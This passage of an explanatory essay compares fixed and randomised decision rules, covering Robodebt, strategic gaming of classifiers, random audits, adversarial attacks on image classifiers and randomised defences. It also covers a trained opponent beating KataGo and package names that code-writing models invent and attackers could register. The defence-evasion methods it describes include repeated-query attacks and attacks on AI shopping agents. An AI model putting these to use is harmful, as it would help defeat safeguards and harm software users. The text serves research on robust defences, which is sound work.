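Defenders of fixed rules can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that consistent errors are easier to undo than scattered human errors. An agency can rerun a rule on old cases, find everyone it affected, and correct all their cases together. In 2020 the Australian government reduced to zero all debts that it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It could do this because the debts shared an identifiable flaw. By contrast, in the earlier example of the benefits office, caseworkers believed 90 people who had falsely claimed a good excuse,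 and the office would have to reopen every file to find them.

A serious consistent error is also easy to find if somebody checks a few decisions against the facts. In its first review, Michigan found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong. At that rate, about 19 in a random sample of 20 would be wrong. The agency could have drawn such a sample in the system's first month.

A check on a consistent rule has to use facts from outside the system, because an agency that reruns an averaging formula on the same incomes will get the same debts. Michigan needed weekly wages, which employers had but often didn't supply. An organisation that uses a language model must also have kept the version that made the decision, which may not be possible if the supplier withdraws it.

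Somebody with authority must also want to correct the rule. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019. During those years, tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. In Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision charts for fraud but that his advice "went unheeded", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. Even then, she told the Department of Labor that she could find no rule against automatic findings.

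Compensating people takes longer than switching off a program. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those falsely accused until January 2024. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Examiners will disagree about some of these cases, and the agency will have to accept that noise, with little benefit if they only consult the same charts.

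## Can people game a rule that never varies?

The error formula leaves out how people react to the rules used to judge them. They can adapt their behavior to a rule more easily if it never changes.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could select students by the number of books their parents own, and this would work well on past data. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads. Their children would be no better at school, so the number of books would lose its value as a predictor. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

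### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game. The institution moves first by publishing a classifier f. A person with features x then presents whichever features z give her the largest value of

f(z) − c(x, z)

Here x stands for the facts about her before she reacts to the rule, such as her income and the number of her credit cards, and z for any other set of facts she could present instead. The term f(z) is the value to her of the decision on z, and c(x, z) is what it costs her, in money or trouble, to get from x to z. Keeping x costs nothing. If a rejection is worth 0 and an acceptance is worth 1, she will change her features only if she can get accepted for less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues score the two outcomes −1 and 1, so in their version she would spend up to 2.)

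The model assumes that nothing an applicant changes affects whether she will repay a loan or do well at school, so the institution wants its decision on her altered features, z, to match the truth about her original features, x. Every change counts as gaming under that assumption, but in practice some changes may make an applicant more likely to repay. A borrower who opens extra credit cards to improve her score is no safer than before, but one who pays off a debt may be, and a lender should welcome a rule that encourages that.

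A fixed rule can compensate for gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100, those with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of passing. If the pass mark is 50, applicants at 48 and 49 will buy the points they need, and the institution will wrongly accept them. If the pass mark is 52, an applicant at 49 needs three points, which cost as much as passing is worth, so she doesn't buy them. Applicants at 50 and 51 buy points and pass. The institution makes no mistakes, but some qualified people have to pay for points that add no information about them.

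Hardt and colleagues proved that institutions can often find such a rule. For a broad class of cost functions, their algorithm learns from examples and gets close to the best possible accuracy. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many famous problems that have no known fast solution. The researchers tested the algorithm on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated how spammers would respond. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had partly misjudged the spammers' costs.

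### Two tests and a coin

Suppose an employer has two tests, A and B, and an unqualified applicant would fail both. She can pass either one by gaming it, but she loses c for each test she games. Passing is worth 1 to her. If the employer always uses test A, she games it whenever c is below 1, for a net gain of 1 − c.

Now suppose the employer tosses a coin to choose the test after she has prepared. If she games one test, she passes half the time and gains 0.5 − c on average. If she games both, she always passes and gains 1 − 2c. Both are negative when c exceeds 0.5, so the coin toss deters her when c is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, gaming both gains her twice as much as gaming one, so she games both.

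| Cost of gaming one test | Gain if the test is known | Gain from gaming one test, coin toss | Gain from gaming both tests, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When gaming costs 0.3, flipping a coin doesn't help the employer. The applicant still passes, but she wastes 0.6 on preparation instead of 0.3.

The coin toss also works only if she has to prepare before she learns the result. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) separates models in which people respond to the odds from models in which they see the chosen classifier before responding. If the employer announces the result a month ahead, the applicant can game that test as if it had always been the rule.

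The employer could deter gaming equally well without the coin by requiring everyone to pass both tests. Gaming both costs 2c for a gain of 1, so it is again not worthwhile when c exceeds 0.5. The coin's advantage is that each applicant takes only one test. The coin also weakens the temptation for an applicant who honestly passes A but fails B. If the employer requires both tests, gaming B is worth 1 to her, so she does it whenever c is below 1. With the coin, she already has an even chance of passing, so gaming B is worth only another 0.5. But two identical applicants of this kind may get different results, an inequality that consistent rules are meant to prevent.

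### When a random rule is more accurate

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) models an institution that announces a probability distribution over classifiers and draws a new classifier for each person. People know the distribution but not which classifier they will face, so they respond to their average chance of acceptance.

Their theorem compares the best randomised rule with the best deterministic one. The randomised rule is never less accurate, because a distribution can put all its probability on a single classifier, which makes the best deterministic rule one of the options. It is strictly more accurate if two conditions hold:

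- even the best deterministic rule makes some mistakes once people have responded to it
- at least two deterministic rules tie for best, and no way of responding is a best response to both

Geary and Gouk think ties between rules are realistic when the data contain overlapping information. One good rule might then rely on some facts and another on different ones, so a person would have to manipulate both sets of facts to game both rules.

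The proof of the strict gain uses a fair coin to choose between two such rules, f and f′, each with error R. No behaviour is a best response to both rules. Suppose people's behaviour is a best response to f. Then f still has error R, but f′ has a lower error because the behaviour is not a best response to it, so the average error is below R. If the behaviour is a best response to neither rule, both errors are below R.

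The proof assumes that the institution benefits whenever people fall short of their best response. This is true when only unqualified people game, as in the example of the two tests, but it can be false when qualified people also need to adapt. Suppose 100 applicants look identical, 90 are qualified, and each must spend 0.7 preparing for a test to pass it. If the employer always uses test A, everyone prepares and passes, and the employer makes 10 mistakes. The same is true of test B, so both conditions hold. But if the employer chooses the test by tossing a fair coin, nobody prepares, everyone fails, and the employer makes 90 mistakes. A biased coin can't bring the number below 10 either. The strict gain therefore needs an extra assumption, roughly that adapting to the rule helps only the people who ought to fail.

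The model also assumes that everyone faces the same costs and weighs them correctly. Applicants who misjudge the odds may game anyway, and wealthier applicants may find it worthwhile to game both tests when others can't afford to game one. The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. Geary and Gouk show that as an institution's data grow, its error approaches the best possible at about the same rate whether it is learning a randomised rule or a deterministic one.

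### The temptation to stop randomising

Braverman and Garg count both the institution's mistakes and the effort that qualified people waste. In their example, scores run from 1 to 100, and the institution could accept nobody at 48 or below, a third of applicants at 49, two thirds at 50, and everyone at 51 or above. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chances by at most a third, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining the point, so nobody tries to raise their score.

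With one applicant at each score, this lottery makes two thirds of a mistake on average, while a fixed pass mark of 52 makes none. But under the fixed pass mark, the applicants at 50 and 51 put a total of 1 unit of effort into gaining extra points. If one mistake is as bad as 1 unit of wasted effort, the lottery does less harm overall. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a wide class of assumptions about the effort needed to change features, the rule that best balances accuracy and wasted effort gives people no reason to change theirs.

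The lottery gives the institution a reason to abandon it. Once applicants stop gaming, their scores are accurate, and the institution could avoid all mistakes by quietly accepting everyone who scores 50 or more. If applicants expect this, they will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg show that the same temptation exists for every randomised rule that is more accurate than all deterministic rules, so randomising works only if the institution can commit to continuing it.

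Sticking to a lottery is harder still when many institutions judge the same people. One college among hundreds has little influence on whether students game their test scores, so it gains little from its own lottery and can make better decisions without it. Braverman and Garg suggest giving institutions noisier information instead, since a college can't use details it never receives.

The temptation to settle on one rule can disappear when attackers never stop gaming the system. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender, such as the operator of a spam filter, and an attacker who choose their strategies at the same time. If the filter always blocked messages with ten or more links, spammers would include nine. In the model, the defender must randomise, but she needs only a small set of rules, each of which flags behaviour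 that would gain an attacker more than some threshold. The attacker mostly imitates normal users, but only in the ways that benefit him most. Because he keeps attacking, the defender gains nothing by settling on one rule. The analysis covers a single choice by each side, and an attacker who can keep trying may eventually meet a lenient rule.

### Secrecy

An institution could also keep its rule fixed and hide it, as Fannie Mae does with the weights in its software. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers asked members of the public to donate their data to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

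People who only partly know a rule will still respond to it, and they may do so badly. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the effect on a firm that has already allowed for gaming in its rule f but keeps the rule secret. Applicants form an estimate f̂ from other people's results and respond to that. The "price of opacity" is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

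where err(f, f̂) is the firm's error rate when people respond to their estimate, and err(f, f) is its error rate when they respond to the true rule. A positive price means that the firm would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

This can happen with the pass mark of 52, which the institution chose because it expected a qualified applicant at 50 to buy two points. If she believes the pass mark is 51, she buys one point and fails.

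Secrecy can also prevent mistakes, by causing unqualified applicants to be rejected, but it can't prevent more mistakes than the published rule would have made. Secrecy must therefore add more mistakes than it prevents if the share of people whose results it changes is more than twice err(f, f), the published rule's error rate. For instance, if the published rule would be wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 12%, at most 5 of those 12 points are corrections and at least 7 are new mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone whose result changes would have been accepted under the published rule but is rejected under secrecy.

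A simulation used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending platform. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants could see only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each could learn from 4,096 results. Among qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule, roughly half failed when they had few results to learn from. People with many contacts on the platform could estimate the rule better, so secrecy favours them.

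These numbers come from simulated responses, and borrowers counted as "qualified" if Prosper's own system gave them a good risk score, whether or not they repaid. In other cases, hiding the rule can make its decisions more accurate. A firm could also adjust its rule if it could predict what applicants would guess. But the simulations undermine the assumption that a rule designed for applicants who know it will work at least as well when it is hidden from them.

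A secret fixed rule also tends to get easier to work out with use, because each decision is a clue to it. But if the employer tosses a coin after applicants have prepared, the result stays unpredictable even if everybody knows the odds.

### Drunk drivers and fish sellers

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested the value of unpredictability in law enforcement, run with the police in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Local police chiefs named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then always held their evening checkpoints at the best place, while others rotated at random among the three. Stations in a control group made no special effort and almost never held checkpoints.

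Compared with the control group, stations with rotating checkpoints had 35% fewer accidents at night and 36% fewer deaths, though the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary of the project, puts the reductions for rotating checkpoints at 29% and 30%.

The arrests suggest that drivers learned. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often. There was no such decline at rotating checkpoints, even though two of the three places in the rotation were expected to yield fewer arrests.

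Rotation made the checkpoints harder to predict, but it also spread them over three roads instead of one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of surprise and coverage. Rotation also isn't always best. Banerjee and colleagues used a model of how drivers learn to simulate other campaigns. If drivers had begun with accurate beliefs about how the police operate, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. Concentrating checkpoints can work better when the main task is to show people that a crackdown has begun.

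Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, found a similar pattern in Chile. Inspectors visited market vendors who were selling illegal fish, and researchers sent undercover shoppers to see what the vendors were actually selling. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. They also worked less well when they were frequent, because each visit taught the vendors something about the inspectors' routine. According to a research brief on the trial, also called *Slippery Fish*, vendors responded by hiding the fish and freezing it.

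### Random checks on a fixed rule

The police in Rajasthan randomised where they checked for drunk drivers but kept the same standard for what counted as drunk. A lender can likewise keep its scoring rule fixed and verify some applicants' claims at random.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) treats such audits as a penalty on faking. In its example, a rejected applicant can make up the missing points by earning a credential, which reduces her payoff by 0.6, inflating her income, which reduces it by 0.3, or misreporting her assets, which reduces it by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and detection is worth −1, so detection leaves her 2 worse off than success. If the probability of detection is p, faking therefore reduces her expected payoff by 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the fake, plus 2p.

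If p is 5%, misreporting her assets costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so she does that. If p is 40%, misreporting her assets costs 1.0 and inflating her income costs 1.1, so she earns the credential instead. Raising p leads her to improve rather than game the score, even though the scoring rule stays the same. Any p above 20% makes the credential her cheapest option.

Audits have an important advantage over randomised decisions, because two honest applicants with the same facts can still count on the same answer. They also let a lender keep using a fact that predicts repayment but is easy to fake. Without audits, the lender might have to ignore that fact, which would hurt people who report it truthfully.

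In this model, behaviour depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from detection. A 20% chance of losing 2 deters her as much as a 2% chance of losing 20. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare will prefer more checks with milder ones. Michigan's heavy penalties for mostly baseless fraud findings show that this concern is practical. For the same reason, the best amount of auditing is the least that deters faking.

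### One test for every employer

If many employers buy the same screening software, an applicant who learns to game it can use the same trick on all of them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) provides a way to analyse this. Unlike the basic model of strategic classification, its model allows people to improve themselves as well as game the rule.

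They use the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises her grade the most. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying raises her grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so she studies. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds also makes studying her best choice.

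No weighting would make a student study if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, because she could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes to spare. But Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that rewards higher scores can make studying the best choice, a fixed weighted sum can too. In their model, a teacher who wants to encourage studying can therefore publish a rule that never varies.

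By the same reasoning, a shared test might invite gaming. Suppose a job is worth 1 and ten employers each independently hire 20% of the applicants who pass their test. An applicant who passes at all ten has an 89% chance of at least one offer. She can game one test at a cost of 0.5, or really improve, enough to pass anywhere, at a cost of 0.8.

If all ten employers use the same test, gaming gains her 0.39 and improving gains her 0.09, so she games. If each has its own test, she gives up 0.5 to game one of them for a 20% chance of a job, and she does better to improve. The shared test also makes other applicants likely to game. Since the number of jobs stays the same, much of their effort will cancel out, and the employers will learn less from the results.

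Hedden and Raghavan accept that a crude shared test might be easy to game, but they point out that an applicant facing many different tests may pick one employer and game its test. In their example, each employer hires 60% of those who pass, and gaming a test costs 0.3. Gaming one employer's test then brings the applicant a net gain of 0.3, while improving brings her only about 0.2, so separate tests fail to discourage gaming.

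Hedden and Raghavan also observe that employers could combine their different algorithms into one shared algorithm that averages the scores. Gaming one of ten components would raise the average by only a tenth as much, whereas real improvement would raise all ten. This is the same solution as counting both the test and the homework, and it suggests that the number of independent things a rule measures can matter more than the number of employers who use it. It is a good reply to the claim that any shared rule must invite gaming, but it is less reassuring about a shared rule that relies on one easily faked signal. They also say it is unclear whether combining many firms' algorithms is feasible.

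Separate tests can also reward applicants for resources as well as ability. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of American colleges accept only the SAT admissions test and the other half only the ACT. A student with enough time and money can prepare for both and apply everywhere, while others have to choose one. If every college accepted either test, that advantage would disappear.

People can also learn a rule faster when employers share it. In the Prosper simulation, applicants responded more accurately as they saw more results, and ten employers using the same software produce about ten times as many results as one. But when somebody discovers a trick, the supplier can fix the software for all ten employers at once, while employers with separate tests would each have to find and fix their own weaknesses.

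## Does randomness protect a classifier from attackers?

Applicants who game a rule usually change something about themselves, such as how many credit cards they hold. An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier with a much smaller change to its input, often one that a person would not notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. In one experiment, an ordinary neural network labelled 88% of the test photographs correctly, but it got every one wrong when an attacker could shift each colour value in each pixel by about 3% of its range.

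The attacker in that experiment knew exactly how the network would respond. A defender might therefore keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input, much as the employer in the earlier example tossed a coin to choose between two tests.

### A game that never settles

The experiment comes from *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which made an influential case for randomness. The paper describes a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker alters each input by at most a fixed distance. The attacker tries to maximize the classifier's error rate, and the defender tries to minimize it. The game is in equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs.

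Suppose a classifier separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. If altering photographs takes effort, an attacker who wants cats labelled as dogs will alter only the cats close enough to the boundary to push across it. This leaves a strip on the cat side with no cats in it. Any photograph still in that strip is probably a dog, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip as dog. But this moves the boundary, and the attacker then needs a different attack.

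Pinot and colleagues also proved that in this game, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. The defender can choose at random between her original classifier and the best response to the strongest attack on it. This gives the attacker two classifiers to aim at, but an attack that fools only one of them works only some of the time. In their small example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Moving the boundary permanently stops five of them and makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. Tossing a coin between the two boundaries leaves two of the original attacks intact, halves the success rate of the other six, and adds three that work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

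For the CIFAR-10 test, they trained a network on adversarial examples, a standard defence called adversarial training. They then trained a second network on attacks against the first, and used the first for 80% of inputs and the second for 20%. Under attack, the mixture was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. On unaltered photographs, the mixture was right 80% of the time and the single network 83%.

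### A better attack

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt this defence with several kinds of network and found that the improvement came from a weak test. The standard attack had targeted an average of the two networks. The input change that works best against the average may fool neither network, so the attack could fail even when each network was easy to fool separately. They designed an attack that accounted for each network individually.

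The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under attack.

| Images | One network | Mixture, standard attack | Mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, the mixture looked much better than the single network under the standard attack and did worse under the new one. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of drawing each network, they always got the best result by using only the first network, which is a deterministic policy.

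This doesn't refute the theorem, since the second network only roughly approximated the best reply the theorem calls for. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) worked out when such mixtures can be effective and proposed another way to train them. But gains can be small even when researchers train the whole mixture together. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy under attack by a little more than 1%. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

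### What a coin toss can and can't add

Meunier and colleagues also settled a question that Pinot and colleagues had left open. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium if both the defender and the attacker can randomise.

Points on a line can illustrate the value of randomness. Half of all items are at 0 and belong to class A. The rest belong to class B, with a quarter of all items at −1 and a quarter at +1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. One rule answers B for everything left of −½ and A otherwise, and another answers B for everything right of ½ and A otherwise. Under attack, either rule gets every item wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to move each A item either left or right, and each direction fools only one of the rules. Half of the A items are still classified correctly,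 and the error rate falls from 1 to ¾.

The example is less persuasive than it looks, because a deterministic rule that always answers A is wrong only half the time and so beats the coin toss. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved that for any randomised classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well on average under attack. One such classifier answers B only when the randomised classifier's chance of answering B exceeds some threshold. In the example, that chance is never more than a half, so a threshold of a half gives the rule that always answers A.

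Pydi and Jog (2022) had already shown in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the two-class game has a deterministic equilibrium if the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. The apparent conflict with Pinot and colleagues arises because Pinot's version of the game includes a small penalty.

These results let the defender use any rule whatsoever, but in practice she can use only rules that she knows how to train. Within a limited set of rules, mixing can still help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula:

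error of the mixture = average error of its models − average "matching penny gap"

All error rates here are measured under attack. For a given input, the gap is the chance of drawing a model that some alteration could fool, minus the highest chance of drawing a model that any single alteration would fool. Suppose two equally likely models each have an error rate of 50%. On 20% of inputs, both are vulnerable, but never to the same alteration, so the gap on those inputs is 1 − ½ = ½. If the gap is zero on all other inputs, it averages 10 percentage points, which lowers the mixture's error rate from 50% to 40%. If one alteration fooled both models whenever both were vulnerable, mixing them would not lower the error rate.

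With more than two classes, a classifier that chooses labels at random can beat the best deterministic rule. Suppose photographs of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, and an attacker can alter the photographs of any two of these animals into the same ambiguous image. A deterministic rule has to give each of the three ambiguous images one label. It can protect the cat by labelling both of the cat's ambiguous images "cat", but then the attacker can always disguise the dog and the fox, so the error rate is ⅔. If the classifier instead tosses a coin between the two possible labels each time, every animal has an even chance of being labelled correctly and the error rate is ½. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several such cases and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for randomising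 to help. It does not show that real photographs often meet them.

### An attacker who tries again

These error rates are averages over single attempts. But an attacker may be able to submit a banned image many times, and may need to get it past the filter only once. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

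If a randomised classifier is right about an input with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right on all N tries with probability

p × p × … × p = pᴺ

If a randomised classifier resists an altered input with probability 0.9 on each try, it withstands ten tries with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker gets through about 65% of the time. Even if that probability is 0.99, an attacker with 100 tries gets through about 63% of the time. A deterministic classifier that resists 90% of altered inputs on the first try still resists the same 90% on the hundredth. The attacker can try a different alteration instead, but he could do that against a randomised classifier too.

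Lucas and colleagues then asked how much protection defenders would lose by giving up randomness. They took three published defences that add random noise to an image before classifying it, and made each deterministic by using the same noise every time.

Randomised smoothing adds different noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that averaging over noise makes it possible to prove that no alteration within a certain distance will change the result. With five or more copies, the deterministic version resisted attack about as well as the random one. The random version did worse against an attacker who repeated the attempt, even with the 100 copies its inventors had used. Another defence adds noise and then adjusts the image slightly to make it more typical according to its model. The random and deterministic versions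 of this defence performed almost identically.

The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. The random version was right 88% of the time under attack, but the deterministic version was right only 67% of the time. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the random version's accuracy. Most of DiffPure's protection therefore came from removing the noise, but some variation seemed to help.

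Later tests make it hard to say how much of that 21-point difference was real protection. *ADBM* (2024) used an attack that needed much more computation, running DiffPure's noise-removing model 400,000 times per photograph, and measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.83%. In *TARO* (2026), the accuracy of two standard defences of this kind fell to zero against a newer type of attack, though some more recent defences did better. Randomness can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is by interfering with the attacks researchers use to test it.

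Tests can also underestimate how well a random defence works. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) retested an earlier attack's adversarial examples with many fresh draws of noise and found substantially higher accuracy than originally reported. One possible reason is that an alteration that succeeds on a lucky draw often fails on the next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how such tests should treat randomness. Testing a deterministic version of a defence would avoid this particular problem, and Lucas and colleagues recommend doing so even if the product will be random.

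Fixing the noise has a drawback, however, because the proof behind randomised smoothing no longer holds if the attacker knows which noise the defender will use. Lucas and colleagues concede this, though in their tests this knowledge made almost no difference. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theorem about a similar method, in which the defender draws random settings in advance, keeps them, and takes a majority vote among the resulting answers.

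A vote of this kind makes the more likely result even more likely, whether that result is right or wrong. If each of 11 independent answers is right with probability 0.9, the majority is right 99.97% of the time. If an attacker finds an alteration that lowers each answer's probability of being right to 0.4, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. In that case, one random answer would be safer than the vote against an attacker with a single attempt.

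### Weaknesses that stay in the same place

Attackers can sometimes exploit a system's consistent mistakes instead of altering an image. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any professional. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it. It steered games towards a kind of position that KataGo consistently misjudged, so the method kept working, and human players learned to use it too.

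KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024, researchers tested this repair and two other defences. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. This resembles the cycle that Pinot and colleagues describe, in which every change of boundary leads to a new attack.

Choosing at random among KataGo's top-rated moves probably wouldn't have protected it. If the program misjudges the whole position, it will misjudge most of those moves too. By the formula above, a mixture helps only if its members have different weaknesses, and small variations on one program are likely to share the same ones.

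Language models that write code have a similar problem. They sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist. When Joseph Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. Someone who wants to distribute harmful software could register an unowned name that a model keeps recommending.

These models sample their words at random, so they are already randomised policies. This randomness offers little protection when one wrong answer is much more likely than any other, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in answers to factual questions. Increasing the randomness tends to make matters worse, because the model then invents more package names. A company would do better to use a deterministic rule that checks every suggestion against a list of packages it has approved.

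### What failure costs the attacker

In the work on photographs, an attacker who fails usually loses nothing. Fraud is different, because a failed attempt may cost a criminal the account or the stolen card. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend the earlier game between a spam filter and a spammer to defenders who don't know exactly what the attacker wants. If an attack gains him G when it goes undetected and costs him L when it is caught, and the chance of detection is π, his expected gain is

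G − π(G + L)

Suppose a fraudulent payment is worth $100 to a criminal, and being caught costs him $300. The payment stops being worthwhile once his chance of being caught exceeds 100/400, or 25%. A bank could therefore deter it by stopping, at random, slightly more than a quarter of the payments that look like this one. If it stopped them all, it would also block every honest customer whose payment looks the same. But if being caught costs the criminal nothing, he can expect to profit unless the bank stops every such payment, so he will keep trying.

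Roussillon and Loiseau show that in their game both sides have to randomise in equilibrium. A simple way for the defender to do this is to give each payment its own detection probability, draw a random threshold between 0 and 1, and stop the payment if its probability reaches the threshold. This supports randomness more strongly than the work on photographs does, because attackers risk detection each time they try again. Randomness may still be hard to use in decisions about people. Geary and Gouk note that existing regulations could limit randomised classifiers in some areas.

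Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against some attackers who can't see inside the classifier and have to learn about it from its answers, because erratic answers are harder to learn from. But an attacker can ask the same question several times. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) calculates that a handful of repetitions would expose a randomised version of its own defence. *ADS-C* (2026), which is about preventing people from copying a model, says that averaging repeated answers can undo any randomness that is drawn afresh for each query. Its method therefore uses the same random draw every time an input is repeated. The drawback is that the model always gets the same few inputs wrong.

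Repeating queries is less useful when they are limited. *CREDIT* (2026), which also deals with copying, gave an attacker a fixed number of queries. An attacker who asks every question ten times can ask only a tenth as many different questions, so the copy was worse. The noise helped mainly because the attacker had too few queries to average it out.

Whether an attacker knows about a defence can matter more than whether it is random. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to protect AI agents that view online shop pages. Two of the defences needed little computation. One compressed the image, which is deterministic, and the other added random noise. Both gave some protection against attackers who didn't know about them, but lost most of it against attackers who did. An attacker who knows that a system adds noise can't predict the next random draw, but he can look for an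 alteration that works on most draws.

An operator who randomises can also limit the number of attempts. At p = 0.9, an attacker with three attempts gets through 27% of the time, compared with 65% for an attacker with ten. The limit has to apply to the attacker rather than the account, since someone with four accounts would have twelve attempts.

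## What happens to people when many institutions use one model?

Someone who applies to several employers hopes that each application will be a fresh chance, as each attempt is for an attacker facing a randomised classifier. She loses those chances if the employers all use the same deterministic model and threshold. How often this happens depends on what the employers share and how similar their decisions are, and researchers have only recently begun to measure these things.

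### Failing the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' failure rates

The product is the share we would expect if the failures were independent. For the three lenders in the earlier example, it is 0.8%. If they share one model, which rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants, the measure is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. A value of 1 means the institutions fail the same people no more often than they would by chance. A "failure" can be a wrong answer or just a rejection. Rejections are easier to count in hiring because people disagree about who deserves a job.

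The researchers expected systems built from shared components to fail the same people more often. They tested this by training separate models on American census records to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people or each learned from its own random sample. Across this and two other datasets, sharing the training data generally increased homogenization. But the models' error rates were nearly the same either way, so an organisation that checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. In the census data, homogenization was greater when measured for individuals than for racial groups.

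The effect of sharing faded as the samples grew, perhaps partly because a larger sample is less likely to leave out a small group. Cohen and colleagues identify such omissions as a source of shared errors. If a rare kind of creditworthy borrower makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 500, the chance is below 1%.

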